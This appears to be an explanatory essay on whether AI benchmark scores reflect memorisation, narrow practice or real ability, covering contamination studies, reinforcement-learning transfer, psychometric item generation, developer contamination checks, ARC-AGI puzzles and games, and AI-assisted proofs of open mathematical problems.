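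The dose the researchers describe as natural is natural only for a benchmark like MBPP, whose questions are commonplace. The rate they found for MuSR was zero. They also duplicated all 125 stories at once, so murder mysteries made up 5% of the training examples. The experiment shows that a small share of near copies can raise scores on held-out questions, but not that published MuSR scores are ten points too high.

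### What a held-out half can establish

An evaluator who suspects that a developer trained on half of MuSR might compare the model's scores on the two halves. Similar scores, such as 87.9% and 87.3%, would rule out memorised answers as the main explanation, but a model that has learned only how to solve this kind of mystery would also do equally well on both halves. Benchmarks with both public and private questions have the same problem, because the private questions usually come from the same source and are written in the same way. A held-out half can therefore show that the gain extends to new questions of the same kind, but not that the ability transfers.

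Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model scores well above chance. Their own controls mostly don't meet this standard. Olmo scored about 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, and very hard tests are poor at detecting improvement. The standard error was about 3.3 points, so a gain of five points could easily go unnoticed. ARC Challenge consists of school science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice at logic puzzles to help with those. Transfer from MuSR or ZebraLogic may therefore have gone undetected. This doesn't undermine the conclusion about held-out halves, because matching scores on the two halves are compatible with either a narrow skill or a broad one.

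The size of the gains partly depended on the solutions that Olmo imitated. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 91.6% on the MuSR mysteries. When the researchers used solutions by GPT-4.1 mini, which scored 84%, Olmo reached only about 82%. A similar story on a web page wouldn't include a strong model's reasoning. The researchers also used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by adjusting a small set of added parameters, on models with at most 9 billion parameters. A larger model might learn something more general from the same examples, or might have little left to learn from them.

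The researchers warn against reading their work as a debunking of language models. They also raise an objection to the whole project, that shallow generalization may be good enough for most practical purposes if developers can train models on every common kind of task. Shallow generalization would still be a poor guide to how a model will handle an uncommon task.

### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

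The models in these experiments learned by imitating written solutions. Developers of leading models also rely heavily on reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful attempts and may transfer differently. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open-weight models that did well on mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with reinforcement learning did much better outside mathematics than those trained by imitation, which often lost other abilities.

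More recent results are less tidy. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, gave two models reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. These are some of their scores, in percent:

| Benchmark | Qwen3-14B before | Qwen3-14B after | Gemma-3-12B before | Gemma-3-12B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
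| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 14.0 | 25.2 | 17.4 | 21.8 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| ToolUse (using software tools) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |

Qwen improved at programming, science and planning without being trained on them, which is more transfer than Olmo showed after training on MuSR. But it got worse at using tools and following instructions. Gemma, trained on the same problems as Qwen, got worse at science and planning and better at using tools. So a gain in mathematics did not predict how a model's other skills would change.

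Cheng and colleagues attribute this to training favouring some strategies over others. Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies per question before training and 2.66 after. The model improves at other tasks that need a favoured strategy and gets worse at those that need a strategy training has crowded out. Qwen also started as a base model, while Gemma had already learned to follow instructions, so part of Qwen's wider improvement may come from learning to give answers in a usable form. On CoQA, a test of answering questions about a passage, Qwen rose from 11.8% to 53.6%, which is hard to explain by better reasoning alone.

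Whether an evaluator finds transfer can also depend on which test serves as the control. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), a small Qwen model improved at mathematics after training in any of four domains, but improved at logic and puzzles mainly after training on logic and puzzles. An evaluator who used a mathematics test as the control would have found transfer that they would have missed with a puzzle test.

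### Reinforcement learning on larger models

*Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (Mehta, Ritchie and Chen, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against expecting only narrow gains. The researchers trained Kimi K2.7 Code, a model with a trillion parameters, on 1,700 programming tasks written by experts. The model earned a reward for each requirement it met, but nothing if it broke a feature that already worked. Its scores rose by 4.7 to 20 points on all six outside benchmarks tested. None of the training tasks overlapped with these benchmarks, four of which came out after the researchers had collected the tasks.

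On DeepSWE, a test of adding features to existing software, the original model's typical failed attempt still passed 86% of the tests for the new feature. The researchers read cases chosen from tasks that only the trained model had solved. In those cases, the trained model was better at finishing the job, covering every requirement, testing its own work more widely and leaving existing features intact. Because of how the cases were chosen, they illustrate the improvement but don't show how common each change was.

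All three researchers work at Surge AI, which sells training data and so has an interest in showing that such data works. The largest gain, 20 points on a test of very long projects, came from solving five of 20 tasks instead of one. All six benchmarks involve programming or command-line work, and the training tasks had the same formats as two well-known families of benchmarks, so this is fairly near transfer. Mehta and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment of their own in which the training and test tasks differed more. Training on office work, with no programming tasks, raised a model's score on SWE-Bench Pro from 20.5% to 26.3%.

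Two developers of large open-weight models report different results on whether training gains extend to other kinds of task. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) found that training a 309-billion-parameter model on about 120,000 programming environments also improved its other work with tools, its mathematics and its general reasoning. DeepSeek's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) found that reinforcement learning limited to programming and web search did not improve scores on tests of using other tools, whereas training on a wide variety of artificial tasks did. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the models, training tasks and tests all differed. Given both results, an evaluator can't assume that a leading model's gains from reinforcement learning are narrow or that they are broad.

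## Newly written questions for old tests

To find out how much of a score depends on a benchmark's particular questions, an evaluator can write new ones and see whether the model does worse. The comparison is fair only if the new questions are as hard as the old ones, and even experts often misjudge difficulty. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* (Sommer and Arendasy, 2025) reviews studies in which experts predicted how hard test questions would be. The correlation between predicted and actual difficulty ranged from 0.10 or less to 0.80. Psychologists who need many questions of known difficulty therefore use automatic item generation, in which a program writes test questions ("items") to a plan.

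### An arithmetic template

The plan is usually an item model, a template with fixed and variable parts, which Gierl and Lai, in *Automated Item Generation*, compare to a mould. Here is an invented one:

*Name* buys *n* *things* at *p* dollars each and pays with a 100-dollar note. How much change does *name* get?

The answer is 100 − *np*. If *n* ranges from 3 to 6, *p* ranges from 4 to 9, and the program can choose from ten names and five kinds of goods, it can produce 4 × 6 × 10 × 5 = 1,200 questions with their answers.

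Radicals are features that change a question's difficulty, and incidentals are features that don't. *Automatic Item Generation Measurement Models Respecting the Stochastic Sampling Space* (Jahn, Jendryczko and Nussbeck, 2026) gives the example of a test in which people memorise a list of numbers. The number of digits is a radical, because 135 is harder to remember than 46. The exact digits are incidentals, provided the program leaves out easy numbers such as 22. In the shopping template, the name and the goods are incidentals, and the number of arithmetic steps is a radical. *Developing a Taxonomy of Item Model Types to Promote Assessment Engineering* (Gierl, Zhou and Alves) calls questions that differ only in incidentals "isomorphs" and questions that differ in a radical "variants".

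Next comes calibration. Test developers give some of the questions to a sample of people and estimate the difficulty of each with item response theory. They can also estimate how much each radical adds, using the linear logistic test model:

b = b₀ + w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + …

*b* is the question's difficulty, *b*₀ is a starting value, each *q* is how many times a feature occurs in the question, and each *w* is the difficulty that one occurrence adds. Suppose *b*₀ is −2, every arithmetic step adds 0.6, and multiplying by a two-digit number adds another 0.5. The shopping question has two steps, so its difficulty is −0.8, and a person of average ability has a 69% chance of solving it. Adding a delivery charge would create a third step and lower the chance to 55%. If *n* rose above 9 instead, the chance would fall from 69% to 57%, although the wording and the number of steps would stay the same, so the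 numbers in a template are incidentals only within a limited range.

If the weights are accurate, developers can predict the difficulty of a new question without trying it out. In *Evaluating an Automated Number Series Item Generator Using Linear Logistic Test Models* (2018), Loe, Sun and colleagues built number series from five mental operations and found that all five helped to predict difficulty. Sommer and Arendasy report that predicted and actual difficulty correlated at 0.70 to 0.90 in most studies that chose radicals from a theory of how people solve the questions. Even so, developers often discarded 10% to 30% of the generated questions after calibration.

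Incidentals can also affect scores. Jahn and colleagues describe a shape-memory test in which people got about 9 or 10 out of 20 answers right at the middle level of difficulty. Two versions with the same radicals still differed by 1.1 points in expected score.

### Identical and alternate forms

People's scores rise more when they retake a test with the same questions than when the questions are new. Sommer and Arendasy give average gains of 0.37 to 0.42 standard deviations on identical forms of a test and 0.22 to 0.23 on alternate forms. More than half of the gain therefore remains with new questions, so memory for particular questions can't explain all of it. When only surface features change, the gain is often almost as large as on an identical form. For example, someone who has found a quick way to work out the change for five pens can use it again for four apples.

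A prominent explanation is that people learn which methods work best on which kinds of question while answering the easier ones. They can then use those methods on any question with the same structure. *Automatic Generation of Number Series Reasoning Items of High Difficulty* adds that people can learn the templates through extensive practice, which spoils every question built from them. Changing names and numbers is therefore a reasonable check for memorised answers, but a poor one for practised methods.

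In *How to get really smart* (2011), Freund and Holling studied retesting with figural matrices. Their 189 participants took two tests, the second with either the same questions or a parallel set, and some trained in between. Training raised scores more than retesting alone did, but whether the second test was identical or parallel made no large difference to individuals. That fits the finding about surface features, since a program generated all the matrices by strict rules. Participants varied greatly in how much they gained.

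Freund and Holling also found that the difficulties of the questions differed between the two tests, and concluded that comparing first scores directly with retest scores is problematic even when the questions are carefully designed. For AI evaluators, this implies that two sets of questions may be equally hard for one group of test-takers but not for a more practiced group.

### A new version of GSM8K

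Two studies from 2024 applied these ideas to GSM8K, the grade-school mathematics benchmark. They are now mainly of historical interest, because the best models scored above 95% on GSM8K by the middle of that year. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) commissioned GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems in the style of GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*.

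Writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed a specified number of steps, without help from a language model. Other people then solved each problem without seeing the answer, and the researchers discarded any problem where the solver's answer differed from the writer's. This left 1,419 of 2,108 problems, of which 1,375 passed a further audit. Their answers tended to be slightly larger than GSM8K's, so the researchers dropped some more problems to match the two sets more closely.

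Three checks compared GSM1k with GSM8K. People asked to pick the one GSM1k problem out of five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In a 15-minute test, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems, though a group that small could miss a modest difference. Two models too old to have seen GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but this is weak evidence because models that old solve few such problems and would have shown little difference anyway. None of the checks suggested that the new problems were harder.

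Some models scored up to 8 points lower on GSM1k than on GSM8K. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, and the Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern more weakly. The leading models of the time, including Gemini, GPT and Claude models, showed little or no drop. At an accuracy of about 80%, the standard error of the difference between the two tests is about 1.6 points, so a drop of 2 points could be chance, but a drop of 8 is clear evidence of a real difference.

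To find out whether contamination was the cause, the researchers measured how probable each model found the text of GSM8K's test questions:

(1 / *c*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

The formula adds up the log-probability of each token given the text before it and divides by the number of characters, *c*. A model trained on the questions should assign them a higher probability. Models with higher values tended to have larger drops, but the rank correlation was only 0.36. One model with a large drop assigned the questions a fairly low probability. The Llemma models, whose training data contained a few GSM8K problems, assigned them a high probability but had almost no drop. Zhang, Da and colleagues suggest that developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

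### The same problems with other names and numbers

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with conditions to keep the answers sensible, such as requiring a whole number. For 21 of the 25 models tested, accuracy on the original 100 questions was higher than the average on the new versions. Changing only the names made little difference to average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. The researchers took these results as a sign of possible contamination, and hypothesised that language models imitate reasoning steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

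They also pointed to the variation between the 50 sets of new questions. The best and worst scores of one model, Gemma2-9B, were more than 12 points apart, but chance alone could produce a gap that large. With 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, a score has a standard error of up to 4 points, so the best and worst of 50 such scores would differ by up to about 18 points by chance.

The larger problem was difficulty. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the models and found that the new versions contained larger numbers than the originals. They measured the size of the numbers in a question as:

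γ = Σ log₁₀ *n*

The sum includes the whole numbers written as digits in the question. A question containing 5, 12 and 300 has a γ of about 4.3, and the same question with 8, 45 and 900 has a γ of about 5.5. The researchers then predicted each answer from whether the question was new, its γ, and a separate baseline difficulty for each template.

The drop was statistically significant in 8 of the 20 models before γ was accounted for, but in only four of those eight afterwards. When the eight models wrote a short program to do the arithmetic, larger numbers no longer had a significant effect. So some of the apparent failure to reason was probably difficulty with calculation.

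The other 12 models may still have had a real drop, since a drop of three or four points can easily fall short of significance with only 100 original questions. But the re-analysis undermines the broad claim about reasoning, insofar as that claim rests on changed names and numbers. *LPDS* (2026) uses the same templates with the same ranges of numbers, so comparing its questions with the GSM8K originals would require the same correction.

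In another experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues added remarks that didn't affect the answers to the questions. In one example, a person picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the small kiwis and answered 185. Accuracy fell sharply for every model tested, by as much as 65%. A test writer might have expected such remarks not to affect difficulty, since the necessary arithmetic is unchanged, but they made the questions harder for those models. This is evidence that the models are weak at deciding what matters in a question, though not that they memorised answers.

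### Memorised answers or harder questions

Memorised answers help only with questions that a model couldn't have solved without them. If a model would solve a share *a* of the questions by itself and has memorised the answers to a random share *m*, its accuracy on the original questions is *a* + *m*(1 − *a*). On equally hard new questions it is *a*, so the drop is *m*(1 − *a*). A strong model will therefore show only a small drop, even if it has memorised as many answers as a weak one.

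Harder questions can produce a similar pattern. The table compares models that have memorised 30% of the answers with models that have memorised none of them, but whose new questions are 0.5 harder on the item response theory scale. It assumes that all the questions in a set are equally hard and that no model can get an answer right by guessing.

| Accuracy on the original questions without memorised answers | Drop from memorising 30% of answers | Drop from harder new questions |
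|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 points | 12 points |
| 80% | 6 points | 9 points |
| 95% | 1.5 points | 3 points |

An evaluator who saw only a large drop in weak models and a small one in strong models couldn't tell whether the weak models had memorised answers or the new questions were harder. Easier questions can also hide memorisation. If the new questions were easier by 0.5 logits, a model whose score on the original questions had risen from 60% to 72% through memorisation would score 71% on the new set.

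Comparing models of similar ability helps separate the effect of harder questions from that of memorised answers. If the new questions are harder, all the models should do worse, but if some have memorised answers, only those models should. On GSM1k, some models at every level of performance showed almost no drop while others showed a clear one, so harder questions alone can't explain the result. The small drops among the leading models are less informative. Zhang, Da and colleagues think those models could probably solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. They reason that Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and its developer is unlikely to have kept GSM8K out of only that model's training data.

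A model whose score drops on new questions may still have the skill being tested. Phi-2 lost 6 points on GSM1k but still solved more than half of the new problems, about as many as a model 25 times its size. Even if a score doesn't drop, the model may have only a narrow skill, since training on near copies of a test can raise scores on questions the model has never seen. Ruling that out requires testing the model on unfamiliar kinds of tasks as well as new questions.

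### Rewritten chart questions for Claude Mythos Preview

Developers now make such comparisons themselves. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) includes a check on CharXiv Reasoning, a benchmark of questions about charts from scientific papers. The model scored 86.1% without tools, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 61.5%. Anthropic had filtered the benchmark's images out of the training data, but it searched the pretraining text and found most of the questions with their answers.

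Anthropic rewrote 100 of the questions by hand so that the answers changed. A question about the second-highest line in a chart might become one about the second-lowest. Claude Mythos Preview scored higher on the rewritten questions than on the originals, as did models from Google and OpenAI. Anthropic concluded that contamination was unlikely to have contributed meaningfully to the score.

That is probably right about memorised answers. But all three models scored higher on the rewritten questions, which suggests that these may have been slightly easier, and that could hide a small effect of memorisation. With 100 questions, each score also has a standard error of about 3 points. Neither problem is likely to hide an effect large enough to explain most of a 25-point improvement. The check can't show whether the model had been trained to read charts, because the rewritten questions use the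 same kinds of chart and require the same kinds of answer.

For the SWE-bench family of programming tests, Anthropic removed suspect problems instead of writing new ones. A Claude model compared each solution with the official one and estimated the probability that it was memorised. It looked for identical code where other approaches were possible, and for distinctive comments. If any model's attempt looked memorised, Anthropic dropped that problem for all models. At its reference setting, this removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and reduced the new model's lead over Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. On the full benchmarks, the lead was 13.1 points for SWE-bench Verified and 24.4 for SWE-Bench Pro.

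This is good evidence that copied code doesn't explain the lead, but the filter could miss cases where a model remembered the idea behind a fix and wrote the code differently. Anthropic also noticed that its new model's pass rate held steady as the suspicious problems were added back, while the older models' rates fell. The new model may have memorised solutions to some hard problems that the older ones couldn't solve.

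Anthropic left out a third benchmark, MMMU-Pro, because many of its images were in the training data and the company couldn't readily write equally hard replacements for most of its questions. That decision depended on a search of the training data, so an outside evaluator couldn't have made it with the same confidence.

### Tests that get new questions

Some tests regularly get new questions. The USA Mathematical Olympiad sets six new problems every year, and AI developers use it as a benchmark. In Anthropic's results for the 2026 competition, Claude Mythos Preview scored 97.6% and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. LiveCodeBench, a programming test, records the release date of each contest problem, so evaluators can score a model only on problems published after the model's training data ended.

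Memorised answers can't explain success on a problem that came out after training ended. But developers can train a model on thousands of past olympiad and contest problems, so new ones are usually of a familiar kind. The olympiad also has only six problems, so each is worth nearly 17 percentage points of the score.

Changing the questions makes it harder to compare scores over time. If next year's problems are harder, a new model may appear worse than this year's. Testing both models on the same problems avoids this, as long as the older model is still available. Publishers of human tests can instead repeat some calibrated questions across editions as anchors, but they have to keep those questions secret. Repairs to an existing test can also change scores. When Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work, with its maintainers' latest fixes and a four-hour time limit, Claude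 Mythos Preview's score rose from 82% to 92.1%.

New questions also don't stay new for long. Testing commercial models on GSM1k required sending the questions to the companies' servers. The researchers thought the companies were unlikely to train on these questions, but kept some unused ones in reserve. Templates can produce new questions indefinitely, but the GSM-Symbolic templates are public, so anyone can also use them to produce unlimited training data.

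### Questions written by language models

Language models can write questions far faster than people can, so they are an obvious way to keep a benchmark fresh. Most of the evidence on the quality of such questions comes from tests for people, and Sommer and Arendasy found that few studies did more than ask experts whether the questions looked good. Expert review is a weak check; in one set of pharmacy questions, about 63% passed it with at most minor changes, but many of those later failed when people took them. Weaker candidates did better than stronger ones on some of them.

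Questions written by language models often have more than one correct answer, even when the model gets detailed instructions. Their wrong options are also often too implausible to tempt anyone. In a study of physiology questions written by GPT-4, such options made the questions easier than those by human authors and worse at separating strong students from weak ones. In a study of reading comprehension, about 26% of ChatGPT's questions didn't fit the item response model. These studies used GPT-4 and older models. Current models probably make fewer factual mistakes, but a well-written question can be harder or easier than its author expects, so calibration is still necessary.

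When a language model writes the questions, a "new" one may be a near copy of a question in its training data that the tested models have also seen. A model may also have an advantage on questions it wrote, as GPT-4o apparently did on the MMLU questions it had paraphrased. A benchmark's creators can reduce this risk by having models from several companies write the questions and by excluding each model's own questions from its score.

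A language model can help write a question template, and an ordinary program can then produce the questions, which combines speed with control. Sommer and Arendasy describe a project in which ChatGPT and medical experts built templates for questions about diagnosing patients. The researchers generated 104 questions and gave 35 of them to experienced doctors, whose answers matched the answer key 92.6% of the time. The program can apply a template's rules consistently, but if a rule is medically wrong, every question that depends on it will have the wrong answer.

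## Unfamiliar tasks: ARC-AGI puzzles and open mathematical problems

New questions of a familiar type can show that a model hasn't just memorised answers, but it may still have been trained on thousands of similar ones. Some evaluators therefore look for tasks that no model could have been trained on, either by designing puzzles that they hope are unlike any others or by using unsolved mathematical problems.

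### Intelligence as efficient learning

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can produce skill with enough built-in knowledge or enough practice. He defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, his measure for one task is:

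efficiency = skill × generalisation difficulty / (priors + experience)

Priors are what the system knew at the start, and experience is what it has seen of the task. Generalisation difficulty is how far the task goes beyond that experience. Suppose two systems master a task with a generalisation difficulty of 100, and both have priors of 50. If one needed 50 units of experience and the other 950, their efficiencies are 100/(50 + 50) = 1 and 100/(50 + 950) = 0.1, although their scores are the same. The full measure averages efficiency over a range of tasks.

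Chollet defines these quantities by the lengths of computer programs, and no general method can calculate them exactly. So he proposed a test called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1. It is meant to hold priors and experience equal for everyone who takes it.

An ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three, and then a new grid. The test-taker has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and apply it to the new grid. In an invented example, the first pair starts with a black grid containing three hollow rectangles, each with some blue dots inside. The second grid is the same except that the rectangle with the most dots is now solid red. That rectangle is also the largest, so the rule could be to fill the largest rectangle. The next pair rules this out, because the rectangle with the most dots is again the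 one filled, but it is the smallest. The test-taker must get every cell of the answer right, and has two attempts.

The ARC-AGI puzzles require no language or facts about the world, but they do require "core knowledge", such as counting and the idea that objects hold together. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes this as knowledge that all people share and that children typically acquire before four. To limit how much prior experience could help, the designers gave each puzzle its own rule and kept the official test puzzles secret.

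These precautions control for experience only if the test-taker hasn't practised. A model that has trained on a million similar puzzles has had far more experience than a person seeing the format for the first time. If both get the same score, the model is less efficient by Chollet's definition, but the score doesn't reflect that difference.

Some papers also question the definition of intelligence as efficient learning. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts efficient learning as a sign of intelligence but questions whether intelligence is only that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence.

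### Two versions of the grid puzzles

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the secret puzzles by searching through combinations of hand-written operations. By 2024 the best score had reached 53.5% through test-time training, which fine-tunes a model on a puzzle's own examples before it answers.

In December 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the competitions, announced a breakthrough by OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model. It scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with about 170 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained the tested version on three-quarters of the public training puzzles. The rules allowed this, since those puzzles exist to teach the format and the core knowledge. But ARC Prize had no version without this training for comparison, so the result didn't show how much the training had contributed.

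ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format as the first version but harder rules, and each puzzle takes people about 300 seconds instead of 30. At least two members of the public solved each puzzle, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily solve them all. Crowd-workers averaged 64% on the first version's public evaluation puzzles, according to a study of 1,729 of them cited in *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*.

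The best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% on ARC-AGI-2 at $0.20 per puzzle. Chollet and colleagues also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 31% at $0.81 per puzzle. When the company Poetiq wrapped the model in software that had it refine its answers repeatedly, the score rose to 54%, but the cost rose 38-fold to $31 per puzzle. That increase matters if intelligence is supposed to be efficiency. A survey of ARC methods, *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), found that systems with similar accuracy differed in efficiency by more than a factor of 1,000.

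Entrants largely solved this version of ARC-AGI in the 2026 competition. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Yi-Chia Chen's system scored 91.25% and three other teams passed 85%. The test puzzles were secret and the systems ran offline, so memorised answers can't explain the scores. But the entrants built their systems for this contest, and the puzzle format had been public since 2019, so the results are strong evidence of skill at ARC puzzles but only weak evidence of broader capability.

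### Signs that models had learned the format

Chollet and colleagues found a reason for caution in treating high ARC scores as evidence of general ability, even for leading commercial models, which aren't built for ARC. ARC's files store each colour as a number, and the team's prompt for Gemini 3 Deep Think contained the numbers without naming ARC or any colours. The model's written reasoning still referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta, as ARC does. Matching the two numbers to ARC's ten colours at random would have had a 1 in 90 chance of getting both right.

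This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, but a model could learn the colour code from a few web pages. The foundation suspects much heavier exposure. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), its paper on the next version of the test, explains how a developer could have a model invent puzzles, solve them, check the solutions with a program and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of these puzzles, most of the secret test puzzles would closely resemble one the model had practised on. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both earlier versions, by accident or on purpose, but acknowledges that it can't say how much it raised the scores.

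### Games without instructions

The foundation responded by changing the format. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player can press a few keys or select a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal by playing. Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and serves as a tutorial, and later ones combine what the player has learned.

The score depends on how many moves the model needs. A model scores 100% if it finishes every level of every game at least as efficiently as the human baseline, set by first-time players. Wasted moves lower the score, so 60% doesn't mean the model finished 60% of the levels. Counting moves penalises blind trial and error, and it comes closer to Chollet's definition than counting correct answers does. But the count covers only experience within the game, not reasoning between moves or practice during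 training.

ARC-AGI-3's semi-private games are unpublished, but companies' servers process them during testing. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that verified scores on these games rose from 0.51% in March to 7.8% in July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved the July score. In September, the company's next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. It used fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

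The two set-ups differed in the harness, the software that connects a model to the game and manages its memory. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations. The table includes the December results that Faisal reports.

| Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
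|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, September | 62.7% ($26,098) | 99.9% ($18,817) |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, December | 81.2% | – |

Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8%, which news reports often compare, came from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large gain for two months. Constantin also notes that Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even with its reasoning effort set to "none".

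The standard harness is better for comparing companies because it gives every model the same interface. The adapter seems fairer for comparing models with people, since a person playing a game remembers what they were thinking a minute ago. ARC Prize's description of the adapter doesn't mention any hints about the games, so the lower score seems to reflect an obstacle to performance, like anxiety at a first IQ test.

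Neither score shows why Astra was so much better than Sol. ARC Prize observed that Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand for tracking what was happening. A model with a broad ability to learn new rules would do this, but so would one that had practised on thousands of other grid games. Outsiders don't have the training data needed to tell these explanations apart.

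### Problems that nobody had solved

The solution to an open mathematical problem can't be in a model's training data. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) mentions that by July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a problem from the 1970s.

The conjecture is about graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. A bridge is a line whose removal would split a connected part of the graph in two. The conjecture states that in any finite graph without a bridge, one can choose closed loops so that every line belongs to exactly two of them. The corners and edges of a triangular pyramid are an easy case, because the outlines of its four faces can serve as the loops and each of its six edges borders two faces. The same method works for any bridgeless graph that can be drawn on paper without lines crossing,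 so the difficulty was in graphs that can't be drawn that way.

In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. It concerns the zeta function:

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

Mathematicians extend this function to complex numbers for which the sum has no finite value. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and the hypothesis is that all its other zeros have a real part of exactly ½. If true, it tightly limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and a standard formula for estimating their number would be off by no more than about 1.1 million.

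Nobody could have recalled these proofs, because they didn't exist yet. Skill at a test format can't explain them either, since a proof is either valid or not. They are therefore better evidence of real mathematical ability than any exam score. The Riemann proof is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together, so it is weaker evidence of what Claude could do alone.

Such results are an incomplete measure of ability because the public usually hears only about the successes. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 500 problems will solve five on average, and has a better than 99% chance of solving at least one. Another model that solved five out of ten would be far more capable, but its list of solved problems would look the same. An evaluator can avoid this by choosing the problems in advance and reporting every failure.

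### From mathematics to other fields

Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can master any field if the training data cover it well and a program can check the answers. Mathematics meets both conditions and many kinds of work don't, so by their account great mathematical skill needn't extend very far. In January 2026 they also wrote that machines that adapt efficiently enough to produce paradigm-shifting innovation were "firmly within the realm of science fiction". The Riemann proof makes that claim harder to defend, although a proof that combined known techniques in a new way would still fit their account.

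GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a famous open problem, yet it scored 7.8% on games that ordinary people can finish. This contrast may overstate how narrow its skill is, because OpenAI's researchers found that they could triple the model's scores by changing two settings, so that it kept its earlier reasoning and condensed long conversations. Tripling its official scores would still only raise them from 7.8% to about 23% on the semi-private games and from 13.3% to about 40% on the public ones.

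Zeng and colleagues raised the result on the public games to 95.4%, still without changing Sol's weights. Their harness has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the game so far, and use it to plan. This harness gives the model more help than a better memory does, because it supplies a strategy that human players must find for themselves. But a large part of Sol's apparent weakness came from how people ran it, so its first score is poor evidence that mathematical skill doesn't carry over.

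The later successes aren't good evidence that it does. Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team sees the same abilities behind the year's proofs and the ARC-AGI-3 results: setting goals, planning, memory and exploration. That may be so, but developers were improving their models in many ways at once, so both skills could have improved without one causing the other. Experiments that gave models extra training only in mathematics found mixed effects on their other skills, though those models were much smaller.

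Results from office work are less impressive. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong tested six models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch would expect of an employee, not even the two in the title, which are among the best at ARC-AGI-3. Near-perfect play in unfamiliar games therefore doesn't guarantee adequate office work. The result doesn't rule out transfer, because a model can improve a great deal and still fall short of a fixed standard.

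### Unfamiliar to whom?

Whether a task is unfamiliar to a model depends on what the model was trained on, which outsiders rarely know. The designers of ARC-AGI-3 could check only how much their games differed from existing video games and from one another. Under one of their checks, two games are too similar if a single program can solve both and is at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two separate programs, one for each game.

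That is a lenient standard. Suppose the shortest program that solves each game has 300 lines. A program that solves both must also have at least 300 lines, half the combined total of 600, so the check would reject only games that are practically identical. The check also doesn't cover games that a developer may have built privately for training. The developer could compare those with the benchmark's games, but an outside evaluator couldn't.

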